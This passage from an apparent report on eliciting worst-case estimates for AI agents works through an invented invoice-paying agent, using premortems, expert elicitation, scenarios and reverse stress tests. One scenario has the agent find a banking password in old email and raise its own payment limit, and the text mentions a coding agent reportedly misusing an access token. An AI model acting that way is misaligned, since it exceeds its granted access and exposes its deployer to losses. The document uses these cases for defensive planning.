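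The higher figure was more accurate, since over 90% of deaths are natural. But splitting unnatural deaths into accidents, homicides and others also raised that estimate, from 32% to 53%, making it much less accurate. Naming the parts of a category thus tends to raise its judged probability, whether or not the original estimate was too low. Sloman and colleagues (2004) found, however, that listing unusual examples of a category could lower its judged probability.

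People can judge a detailed story to be more likely than the broader event that contains it. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked one group for the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the following year. The average answer was 2.2%. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average answer was 3.1%. Every flood in the second question also counts in the first, so the second probability cannot be higher.

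The earthquake gives a reason for the flood, which makes the flood easier to imagine. A forged email that changes a supplier's bank details makes a payment loss easier to imagine in the same way. An assessor can catch this error by comparing answers, because "any loss above £20,000" must be at least as likely as each particular way of losing more than £20,000.

These effects can also make people overestimate rare harms. When Slovic and colleagues asked about 41 causes of death, people generally overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, though strokes killed 11 times as many. People often give too much weight to dramatic events they hear about and too little to unlisted ones. A deployer could easily spend too much on guarding against the fraud in last week's news and nothing on a fault that nobody has described.

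### "Realistic", "reasonable" and the wish for approval

The thesis students were asked to assume the worst possible course of events, without being told to be realistic, and half of them still gave estimates that were too optimistic. Adding "realistic" or "reasonable" to the request encourages people to leave unlikely outcomes out of a range that is probably already too narrow.

In the hypothetical losses for the invoice agent, the chance of losing more than £20,000 in a year was 3%. Suppose the manager thinks it is 1% and, without saying so, treats anything below 2% as unrealistic. The manager will then give £20,000 as the worst case. If the manager had known the correct chance and used the same cut-off, the answer would have been £300,000. Someone reading the form can't tell that the manager underestimated the chance or applied a cut-off.

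None of these experiments compared "worst realistic case" with "worst possible case" directly, so we don't know how much more of the tail people leave out when asked for a "realistic" case. Some evidence suggests that the word "realistic" distorts answers less when people have to say what they mean by it. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts gave a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then stated how confident they were that the truth lay between the limits. Their 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but considerably better than in earlier studies.

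Incentives can push the answer down further. Buehler and colleagues point out that people proposing large construction projects may deliberately understate the cost and time to win political approval. A manager who wants to launch an agent has a similar reason to name a small loss. Incentives can also bias people's estimates unintentionally. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* reports that paying people for accurate predictions reduces their optimism about finishing times, while paying them to finish quickly increases it.

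Merely telling people that someone will check their predictions may not make the predictions less optimistic. Buehler and his co-authors told some students that the purpose of a study was to assess the accuracy of their predictions, and these students were just as optimistic as those who did not know this. Across both groups, students expected to finish their academic projects in 5.8 days on average and took 10.7.

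Two other changes did help. Students stopped being too optimistic when the researchers told them to connect their past experience with their prediction. And people predicting someone else's finishing time drew more on that person's past, though they tended to overestimate the time. A deployer could therefore get a second answer from someone outside the project, and expect it to be too pessimistic.

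### Asking for the chance of passing a fixed loss

A deployer can fix several loss levels and ask for the chance of exceeding each one, instead of asking for a loss. The manager then has to give a probability for a loss above £300,000 and cannot stop at £20,000. These exceedance probabilities form a rough version of the curve that Kaplan and Garrick recommend.

The closest experimental evidence comes from a slightly different format, in which people divide 100% probability among ranges that cover every possible outcome. Early studies found that the 90% ranges implied by these answers were wider, and contained the true value more often, than the 90% ranges people gave directly. This seemed to show that the format made people consider outcomes they would otherwise ignore.

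Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected another explanation, that people might put a few per cent in every box simply because the box is there. To avoid this problem, they asked participants for a best guess, had only some of them fill in the boxes, and then measured everyone's confidence in the best guess in the same way. In one study, American football fans predicted a team's score and then judged the chance that their prediction was within five points.

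Hu and Simmons expected that asking people to distribute probabilities across boxes would reduce overconfidence. In ten preregistered studies, it sometimes had no effect but usually made people more confident, seemingly by reinforcing what they already believed.

This finding is a strong reason not to expect the format to make people more open-minded. It is a weaker objection to using the format on a risk form, because Hu and Simmons measured confidence in a best guess about ordinary outcomes, and a deployer mainly needs a number for the tail. But if people enter a probability in every box out of politeness, a form with four boxes for large losses will produce a fatter tail than a form with one. Deployers should therefore use the same loss levels for every agent and ask for the reason behind each probability.

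The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses fixed levels for much larger harms. Its panel estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among forecasters with strong records, and 35% among the public. These answers can be compared because all three groups were asked about the same level of harm, but the comparison can't show which group was right.

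### The premortem

Fixed loss levels do not show how a large loss would happen. The psychologist Gary Klein developed the premortem partly to uncover causes that people overlook or prefer not to mention. In *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the list is complete, and the leader looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

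For the invoice agent, the leader might ask the team to imagine that it is next December and the account is empty, and to explain what happened. An employee who knows that nobody tested the daily limit would then be expected to say so. In an ordinary approval meeting, the same remark could sound disloyal.

Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) found in *Back to the Future* that people gave more reasons for an event when they were told it was certain to happen. Setting the event in the past made little difference, and the experiment did not test whether the reasons were correct. Klein relies on this experiment when he says that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to identify the reasons for it by 30%, but his claim is broader than their findings.

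Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem on a university's plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than criticising the plan or listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence helps if people start out too confident, but it does not prove that they found the causes that mattered. Nobody has shown that premortems predict rare disasters better than other methods.

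A premortem is still a useful way to find branches missing from a fault tree, and it takes little effort. Teams should hold it before anyone estimates probabilities, preferably with some time in between, because imagining vivid disasters may make all of them seem likely.

### Separate answers before discussion

Combining several people's answers usually gives a better estimate than asking one person, provided their errors differ. If they talk first, the most senior or confident speaker can pull everyone towards the same number, which makes their errors more alike. In structured methods, people therefore write down their answers privately before any discussion.

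How a deployer combines the answers matters a great deal for rare losses. Suppose five employees privately estimate the yearly chance that the agent empties the account. Four write 0%, and the fifth, who knows that nobody has tested the bank's limit, writes 5%. The average is 1% but the median is 0%, so a deployer that reports the median discards the only answer with any information about the tail. The group should hear the fifth employee's reason before settling on a figure.

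The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) turns this into a fixed procedure. Each person studies the question and answers alone, usually in the four-step format with realistic limits and a stated confidence. Next, the group sees everyone's answers without names and discusses the differences. Each person then gives a new private answer, and the organiser averages these, so the group doesn't have to agree.

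Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested IDEA with 76 people in eight groups, who predicted 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' average answers were almost always more accurate than individuals' answers, and discussion improved the answers further, partly by clearing up ambiguous questions. Researchers could check these predictions fairly soon, which is rarely possible for a loss expected once in 200 years.

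SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, also starts with private judgements, but the group ends by agreeing on one probability curve. A facilitator has each expert write down plausible limits and a few points between them, such as the value they think the true figure is equally likely to be above or below. The experts then discuss their differences and settle on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing them all. This encourages people to explain their reasoning, though a forceful expert may dominate the final stage. There is less evidence on SHELF's accuracy than on IDEA's, because organisations mostly use SHELF for quantities whose true values stay unknown for years.

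The curve SHELF produces can also hide an assumption about the tail. Suppose the experts agree that the agent's next serious loss has an even chance of exceeding £20,000, a one in four chance of exceeding £60,000, and a one in four chance of being below £6,700. A lognormal curve through those three points gives a 0.1% chance of a loss above £3 million. A log-logistic curve, which has a heavier tail, passes through the same points but gives 0.7%. The experts never chose between the two curves, so whoever fits the curve should ask them directly about losses above £3 million.

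### Weighting experts by test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who prove good at stating their uncertainty. In his method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), each expert answers questions from their own field to which the organiser knows the answers. For each one, they give a value with a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a value with a 5% chance of being too low.

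These three values create four intervals. For a well-calibrated expert, the true answers should fall into them in the proportions $p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05)$. If $s_i$ is the share that actually falls into interval $i$, the mismatch is

$$I(s,p)=\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}.$$

With $N$ questions, the calibration score is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck, or $P(\chi^2_3 \ge 2N\,I(s,p))$, where $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

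On ten test questions, an expert's calibration score is about 0.55 if five true answers fall in each of the two middle intervals, and about 0.002 if two fall in each middle interval and three beyond each end. Cooke weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, so that uselessly wide ranges don't earn a high weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

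Colson and Cooke (2017) checked the method on 33 professional studies by setting weights with some of the test questions and scoring the results on the others. The weighted answers beat a simple average in 26 of the studies on a score that combines calibration and narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and the weighted answers were less well calibrated than the simple average on the questions held back. Clemen (2008) had found no clear advantage in a smaller set of earlier studies.

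That trade-off should worry anyone trying not to truncate a tail. A narrow range helps when estimating next year's average cost, but a deployer asking about ruinous losses may prefer the simple average, which keeps more of the disagreement.

An organiser also cannot use test questions to identify who is good at judging very rare events. Ten questions give only a rough check on limits that the truth should exceed one time in 20. For limits it should exceed one time in 1,000, the organiser would need about 1,000 questions to expect to see that happen once. An expert can therefore earn a high weight for judging ordinary losses well and still be badly wrong about extreme ones.

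### The MIT survey of AI risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) applied some of these methods in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from an MIT project on AI risk. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

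For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five classes of severity over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The experts did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, then assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

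| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

False information and dangerous capabilities have nearly the same average severity, but the experts thought dangerous capabilities much more likely to end in catastrophe. A form that asked for one severity score, instead of asking about every class, would not have recorded this difference.

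Of the 24 risks, the experts gave 18 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new measures. Even with practical measures, none fell below 5%. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, states that 18 risks "carry" such a probability. The full paper more carefully describes the figures as averages of expert belief, which nobody has calibrated against real frequencies.

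The figures may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031 at no more than one in four. The MIT panel put the chance that a single category of risk would cause far more deaths or the same financial loss nearly as high. The comparison is imperfect because the MIT definition also covers harms such as the collapse of democracy and does not require a single event.

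The form's five boxes may also have contributed. Hu and Simmons suspect that people put a few points in every class when a form gives each one a box. If some experts did this, every risk would receive some probability of catastrophe. The survey has no comparison group that could show how much of the 5% floor comes from this.

Between 34 and 163 experts judged each risk, and they disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is also the hardest part to check. Readers cannot add up the 24 probabilities, because one disaster could belong to several categories. After a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion but left the class below ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss has no class.

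A deployer could borrow the format but would need much smaller amounts, because the MIT scale puts the loss of the invoice agent's entire £3 million account in the same "substantial" class as a loss of $100 million.

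## Using several scenarios and working backwards from ruin

Besides estimating probabilities, planners use scenarios to work out how a disaster might start and who would have to act. Each scenario describes one way events could unfold, and planners usually write a few contrasting ones. Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace the practice to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business about 20 years later.

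### How Shell used scenarios

Pierre Wack, an economist who led this work at Shell, thought forecasts were dangerous because they are usually right. He explains in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasters mostly assume tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts fail when a large change comes. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

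A forecaster tries to pick the most likely future, while a scenario planner describes several without claiming that any of them will happen. A risk register scores each event so that officials can compare it with others. Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers thought their business worked.

Shell's early scenarios, built by Wack's team in France, combined two obvious uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether the government would liberalise the oil market. The four resulting scenarios were logical, but they did not help anyone make a decision. A risk form that lists a low, a medium and a high loss without giving a reason for any of the figures has the same weakness.

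The team then looked for consequences that were already on their way. Wack compared this to heavy monsoon rain in the upper Ganges, which will reach towns downstream on roughly predictable days. In the oil market, demand was rising fast, but no major exporter had both large reserves and a pressing need to spend more money. Producers would therefore want to limit output and raise prices. In September 1972 the planners told Shell's top managers to expect a disruption. Their scenarios placed it in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973.

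To show managers how much their usual outlook assumed, the planners also worked out what would have to happen for business to continue as before. Wack called this the "three-miracles" scenario. Explorers would have to find enough oil in every region at once, producers would have to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no disruption could ever require spare capacity. Shell's own staff put the chance of sufficient discoveries at 30% for each region. If the three regions are independent, the chance of sufficient discoveries in all of them is 2.7%.

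A deployer can also work backwards from a reassuring worst case to the conditions it depends on. For £20,000 to be the most the invoice agent loses in a year, someone must notice the first wrong payment before the agent makes a second, no forged instruction can affect more than one invoice, and no software fault can repeat. A manager who writes those conditions down will probably want to raise the figure.

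### Choosing scenarios that differ

Wack came to think that the six scenarios Shell used in 1972 were far too many. With only three or four scenarios, a deployer has no room for several versions of the same story. A forged email that costs £20,000 and another that costs £300,000 differ in size, but both mainly test whether anyone checks changed bank details. The scenarios should also differ in how the harm comes about.

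| Scenario for the invoice agent | Mechanism | Size of the harm | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged email redirects a batch of payments | An outsider deceives the agent | £300,000 | An independent check of bank details |
| The agent misreads a new format and underpays 300 suppliers | A fault with no attacker | A few hundred pounds per supplier | A record of how it read each invoice, and staff to correct the accounts |
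| A thief uses an administrator's password to remove the daily limit | One weakness disables several safeguards | £3 million | Separate passwords and emergency credit |
| The model's supplier suspends service for a week | The agent stops working | 2,000 late payments | People who can still pay invoices by hand |

The last column gives a quick way to find redundant scenarios. If two scenarios call for the same preparations, one of them can be dropped. The underpayments cost the least, but they stay in because they call for different preparations from the others.

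Chemical companies use "what if" analysis to find mechanisms. A team from several disciplines asks what could go wrong at each point in a process and discusses whether the consequences would be acceptable. The Royal Academy of Engineering classes this as a form of red teaming, in which an independent group challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions. For the invoice agent, the team might ask what happens if an invoice arrives twice, the supplier has changed its name, or the approver is on holiday.

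Insurers pay particular attention to losses that could occur together. In one of the Academy's case studies, the consultancy KPMG helped an insurer check that its reserves would cover the losses from a major cyberattack. KPMG began with seven general routes of attack and looked for points where losses might accumulate. It used mathematical models for predictable threats with a past record, and brainstorming for plausible threats that had never happened. For severe and unpredictable threats, it studied only the impact and the response. A deployer could divide its risks in the same way, so that it doesn't leave one out for lack of data. The Academy based its case studies on interviews, expert advice and desk research, so they show what practitioners find useful but not which technique finds the most risks.

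Whoever writes the scenarios also needs some protection from the people who will judge them. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, whose director asked in 2005 for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that considered private and foreign space programmes. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own. A private company has been flying NASA's astronauts to the space station since 2020. The rejected scenarios did have some influence, because the centre later formed partnerships like those suggested in one of them. But if the leaders had been choosing a "worst realistic case", they would have excluded commercial human spaceflight, which happened within 15 years.

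### Comparing harm with readiness

The Royal Academy of Engineering proposed that British government officials compare the harm an event could do with how ready they are for it, instead of with its likelihood.

Officials first gather data and map how the risks affect one another. For each risk, they write a range of scenarios and estimate the harm each would cause without countermeasures. They separate consequences that many risks share, such as deaths or power cuts, from those specific to one risk. Next they assess how well the country could prevent, reduce, respond to and recover from each consequence, and name who is responsible. Finally they plot each risk on a chart of impact against preparedness. Risks with high impact and low preparedness take priority, and a risk should move across the chart as preparations improve.

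Working backwards from ruin suits a new technology because a company can test whether it can stop an agent long before it can estimate how often it will need to. It also means the company can't use low probability as an excuse, as TEPCO did.

A company that faces two equally harmful risks and has money to prepare for only one still needs to know which is more likely. The Academy accepts that likelihood is useful for frequent events and for risks where the response can't be expanded quickly. It also warns that good preparations for a risk could lose their funding because they make the risk look safe on the chart.

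The Academy tried the approach on flooding in a workshop that included the environment department and the Environment Agency. The Academy recommended that the government's own trial start with several variations of a single risk, and work on that trial had begun by July 2025. A workshop can show whether officials understand a method, but not whether they are better prepared for a flood.

Assessors will sometimes not know how ready they are. Another Academy case study covers a display that uses traffic-light colours to show the condition of oil and gas wells. A well turns grey when there is too little data to judge it, which prompts someone to find out more. Grey would also be the accurate rating for the invoice agent's daily limit if nobody has tested it.

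### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

Bank supervisors use scenarios to find out whether a bank could survive bad times. In an ordinary stress test, the bank or its supervisor chooses an adverse event, such as a deep recession, and calculates the losses. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) dates its regular tests of British banks to 2014. People often call the chosen event "severe but plausible", but someone has to decide which events are too extreme to count as plausible, just as someone has to decide what counts as "reasonable" in a reasonable worst case.

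A supervisor can set a clear numerical standard for how unlikely a tested stress should be. In guidance updated in July 2026, the Bank of England expects banks to assess their pension schemes against a stress with no more than a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in a year. Even so, there is about a 10% chance of such an event at some point in 20 years, and it could be worse than the one the bank tested.

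A test scenario can also be too mild, and passing it shows only that a bank could survive that scenario. In July 2010, European supervisors published stress test results for 91 banks, and Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed. That November, Ireland agreed an €85 billion rescue programme with €35 billion set aside for its banks, whose losses on property loans had turned out far larger than the test assumed.

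A reverse stress test starts from the other end. The bank assumes that it has failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure, so nobody has to choose a severity in advance. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Reverse stress testing* (2015) sets out what British supervisors expect, which comes down to five steps:

1. Define failure. For a bank, this is the point at which the market loses confidence and the bank can no longer do business, which may come well before its money runs out.
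2. Estimate the level of financial resources at which that would happen. The supervisor may ask for this figure.
3. Look for events that would take the bank there, such as the collapse of a major trading partner, a severe market disruption, or both at once.
4. Judge whether the risk of failure is unacceptably high.
5. If it is, find realistic ways to prevent or reduce it in the time the bank would have to react. This may mean changing the business plan.

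Suppose the company with the invoice agent needs £600,000 of its £3 million for wages at the end of the week and can't borrow at short notice. It couldn't pay its staff if it lost more than £2.4 million. If the bank's daily limit failed, the agent could lose that much in about two and a half hours at its usual pace. If the limit of £500,000 a day held but nobody checked the account for five working days, the loss would reach £2.5 million. An ordinary stress test based on the £300,000 fraud would miss both problems, because the company can survive that loss.

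Keeping the wages in a separate account that the agent cannot reach would cost the company little, and neither sequence of events could then stop it paying its staff. It could still lose £2.4 million, so it should also test the daily limit.

The company should also look for ways to fail that have little to do with its bank balance. If the agent leaked suppliers' bank details, so many suppliers might refuse further orders that production would stop, even though the first loss on the books might be small.

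A reverse stress test starts from ruin but doesn't show how likely ruin is, so someone still has to estimate that. If ruin means the organisation's own failure, the test also misses harms that the organisation would survive, such as an agent ruining hundreds of a large company's customers. To look for these harms, the deployer can repeat the test with ruin defined as an outcome that its customers or suppliers could not recover from.

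### Scenario methods for AI models

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core and estimate how likely each sequence is. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain why this is harder for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and cables with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a language model that way. A model may also fail through a sequence of events that no one included in the assessment.

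In their version, assessors start with the model's capabilities, knowledge and available actions, and look for hazards connected with each. They then build risk pathways, which are chains of cause and effect leading from one of these features to harm in society. They reason along each chain forwards, as in a stress test, and backwards, as in a reverse stress test. For each pathway they estimate likelihood and severity and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

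Wisakanto and colleagues recommend wide probability bands, such as factors of ten, because nobody knows enough to justify precise probabilities. A wide band is often enough for a decision. If the yearly chance of losing £3 million is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is between £3,000 and £30,000 a year. A control that prevents the loss for £2,000 a year is worth buying anywhere in that range, but the deployer would need a better estimate to decide on one that costs £15,000 a year.

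The framework is meant for AI developers, evaluators and regulators, and it focuses on harm to society. A company buying an agent to pay invoices doesn't need to assess everything the underlying model might do, but it can draw pathways for its own agent. One might run from a forged invoice through a changed bank account to a missed payroll, with a note beside each step on what would stop it.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, also calls for scenarios. Its safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced models, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Providers that sign it agree to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. The risks must include loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

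The code binds the model providers that sign it, not ordinary deployers. A deployer could ask its provider which scenarios the provider has assessed, but the answers will cover only part of what the deployer needs, because the provider doesn't know, for example, that a particular customer keeps its payroll money in the account the agent uses.

### Three objections

A detailed scenario will almost certainly not happen exactly as written. Suppose there is a 2% chance this year that a forged email leads the agent to pay a thief. If one in ten such emails arrives on a Friday afternoon, and one in 20 of those imitates the company's largest supplier, the chance of the full scenario is only 1 in 10,000. A manager could use that figure to dismiss the whole 2% risk.

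But the company is preparing for every fraud of that kind, and the telephone check works equally well on any day of the week. The details help people think through what they would do. The probability on the form should be for the broader event.

The Royal Academy of Engineering also warns that readers may take the scenarios as the only likely futures, or assume that one is more probable than the rest. The danger is real because people seldom notice when a list of causes is incomplete. A deployer can reduce it by giving "other" its own row and probability. The deployer can also ask someone who did not write the scenarios to look for a path to ruin that none of them covers, though neither step guarantees a complete list.

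Another fair objection is that writing several scenarios takes too much work. Wack's team in France found that planning for four scenarios in as much detail as Shell's normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work. Shell later built flexible models and used specialists who could quickly estimate the consequences of each alternative. For a single agent, most scenarios need only a few lines, and the company can save detailed work for those that might change a decision. A company with hundreds of agents could write one set of scenarios for each group that shares the same tools and permissions, as long as it also considers what would happen if the whole group failed together.

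### Whether scenarios improve decisions

Shell's success before the 1973 oil crisis made scenario planning famous, but most accounts of it come from people who worked there, and one company's success would be weak evidence in any case. Researchers have since run several experiments, with mixed results.

The most realistic studies were three workshops run by Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), described in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*. Executives and planners judged real investments in American roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. In the first two workshops, each expert gave an opinion before discussing any scenario, after discussing one, and after seeing how the investments fared in all of them.

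Considering several scenarios did not make the experts less confident. By the end of the second workshop, they had changed about 70% of their judgements, but their average confidence had only moved from 81.1% to 81.4%. In two earlier experiments with students, one group became less confident and the other more confident. A deployer should therefore not rely on scenarios to reduce overconfidence.

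A single scenario had a clearer effect. When experts changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful. Whoever picks the only scenario can therefore influence the decision, perhaps without meaning to. The experts changed about 36% of the judgements they had been most certain of, compared with roughly three-quarters of the others.

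In the third workshop, 27 experts chose between committing money to specific projects and keeping more freedom to decide later. The least flexible option's share of their choices fell from 65% to 50% after they worked with several scenarios. The workshops had no control group, so the day's discussion might have had the same effect without scenarios.

Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that showed some of them scenarios and others forecasts. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that worked well across the whole range of possibilities, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. This is the most encouraging result for someone trying not to truncate a tail, although the experiment covered only one kind of decision. Meissner and Wulf (2013)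 found that scenario planning made 252 management students less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded. The students also rated their own decisions as better.

It is less clear that organisations do better as a result. Phadnis and colleagues cite a study in which companies that used scenarios grew faster and made higher profits, but note that successful companies may be more likely to use them. Many organisations also write scenarios and then ignore them. Wack estimated that at most a third of Shell's main decision-making centres acted on the 1972 set. According to strategy+business, most companies that create scenarios find it hard to base decisions on them. Chermack and colleagues describe a review of climate reports from 24 large Australian companies, many of which treated the required scenarios as a formality.

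One way to prevent this is to agree in advance what should prompt action. The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, another of the Academy's examples, covers several possible climates and identifies trigger points for reviewing or strengthening London's flood defences. The company with the invoice agent could decide to suspend all payments to changed accounts after two unexplained changes to suppliers' bank details in one day, and give a named person the authority to do it.

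## A procedure for eliciting worst cases, worked through on one agent

The eight steps below combine access bounds, private estimates and scenarios. They are a proposal, and nobody has tested them as a whole. A deployer would use them in place of the single question "What is the worst realistic outcome if this agent goes wrong?"

| What the single question leaves open | What to ask instead | Evidence for the step |
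|---|---|---|
| 1. How much activity it covers, and harm to whom | "Consider everything this agent does from 1 January to 31 December. Whom could it harm, and how?" | Inferred from engineering practice |
| 2. What the agent is able to do | "What is the most harm its permissions allow before something independent stops it? What if each safeguard fails?" | Inferred from computer security |
| 3. How unlikely is too unlikely | "What is the chance that one incident this year, from any cause, costs us more than £20,000? £200,000? £2 million? If you answer zero, what makes it impossible?" | Direct for private answers followed by discussion, but only on ordinary quantities; mixed for set loss levels |
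| 4. How the harm comes about | "Describe three or four incidents that start differently and need different preparations. Then add one that most of us would call unrealistic." | Direct but mixed for using several scenarios; none for the unrealistic one |
| 5. What the organisation could not survive | "What loss would finish us, or someone we deal with? How could the agent cause it?" | Inferred from bank supervision |
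| 6. Whether safeguards are independent | "What one event, password, person or product could defeat two safeguards at once, or make several agents fail together?" | Inferred from nuclear plants and power grids, with some experiments on agents |
| 7. What the assessor left out | "Which outcomes are we leaving out, why, and who agreed?" | Inferred from aviation and emergency planning |
| 8. How long the answer stays valid | "Which changes would make these answers wrong, and who will notice them?" | Inferred from emergency planning |

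Someone who doesn't need the agent approved should run the procedure. For one agent, five people are enough if at least two come from outside the project. A premortem a few days beforehand gives them a list of harms for the first step. Each person then estimates the chances privately, once before writing scenarios and again after looking for shared weaknesses.

### Limits and first estimates for the invoice agent

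All the company's numbers and test results in this example are invented. At the start, the invoice agent can edit suppliers' bank details. The bank has agreed to refuse payments beyond £500,000 a day, and the finance team believes this limit is on.

The team assesses one year, or about 100,000 invoices. It counts all wrong payments from one cause as a single incident and ignores any money the company might get back. Besides lost money, it lists leaks of suppliers' correspondence and suppliers who go unpaid.

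The access bound for money is £500,000 if the bank's limit works and £3 million if it doesn't. The treasurer confirms that the account does not refill automatically, which rules out the £8 million case. Five people then write down their estimates without talking to one another.

| Yearly chance of an incident costing | Over £20,000 | Over £200,000 | Over £2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's manager | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
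| Payments clerk | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Treasurer | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Security engineer | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Internal auditor | 4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Average, first round | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Average, second round | 5% | 2.5% | 1% |

The manager and the treasurer both answered zero for the largest loss, citing the bank's limit. The security engineer pointed out that nobody had tested the limit, so the treasurer tried to move £510,000 between two company accounts in one day. The money went through because the bank had never switched the limit on. That result is the main reason the second-round average for the largest loss is twice the first-round average.

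The second-round answers put the chance of a loss between £20,000 and £200,000 at 2.5%, between £200,000 and £2 million at 1.5%, and above £2 million at 1%. The account can lose at most £3 million, so that is the top of the last range. The expected loss is then between £23,500 a year, if every loss falls at the bottom of its range, and £65,000 a year, if every loss falls at the top.

### Scenarios, ruin and shared weaknesses

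The team starts from the four earlier scenarios: the forged email, the misread format, the thief who removes the bank's limit, and the week without the model. For the unrealistic one, the security engineer suggests that the agent finds a banking password in an old email and uses it to raise its own limit. The team keeps this scenario, though three of the five call it fanciful, because the coding agent at PocketOS reportedly did something similar with an access token and searching the mailbox for passwords takes only an afternoon.

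The Royal Academy of Engineering suggests asking decision-makers what they would regret most. The finance director would most regret a small supplier going bankrupt because the company failed to pay it, an outcome nobody else had mentioned.

The team works back from ruin. It already knows that losing more than £2.4 million would leave the company unable to pay wages. It follows up the director's answer and finds 40 small suppliers that get most of their income from the company and might not survive two months without payment. A software fault could stop their payments for that long without anyone noticing, because the evening check looks for money that should not have left the account and would not detect missing payments.

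To find shared weaknesses, the team lists its safeguards and marks what each one depends on.

| Safeguard | Supplier record | Administrator's password | Model provider | Finance staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model that flags odd invoices | Yes | | Yes | |
| Approval above £20,000 | | Yes | | Yes |
| Telephone check of new bank details | Yes | | | Yes |
| Bank's daily limit | | Yes | | |
| Evening check of the account | | | | Yes |

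Three of the five safeguards need finance staff. The office is closed between Christmas and New Year, so the company loses all three at once while the agent keeps paying invoices. A thief who knows the company's holidays could pick that week. The company can fix this by pausing the agent whenever nobody from finance is on duty.

### The completed record

The record below fits on one page. The team gave its last estimates after making the changes and running a second test, in which the bank refused the transfer.

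| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exposure | One invoice agent, 1 January to 31 December, about 100,000 invoices |
| Access bound as found | £3 million; all correspondence with 1,200 suppliers since 2020; 400 unpaid invoices a day |
| Access bound now | £500,000, or £3 million if a thief also controls the reserve account; invoice emails from the past 12 months; 400 unpaid invoices a day |
| Yearly chance of losing over £20,000 | 5% as found, 3% now |
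| Over £200,000 | 2.5% as found, 0.5% now |
| Over £2 million | 1% as found, 0.1% now |
| Losses someone could not survive | £2.4 million in a week when wages are due; two months without payment for any of 40 small suppliers |
| Scenarios | Forged email; misread format; thief removes the limit; a week without the model; agent uses a password it finds |
| Shared weaknesses | Finance staff away; supplier record; administrator's password |
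| Left out | Collusion between employees (internal audit covers it); failure of the bank (the agent doesn't affect it); cost of a leak (nobody could estimate it) |
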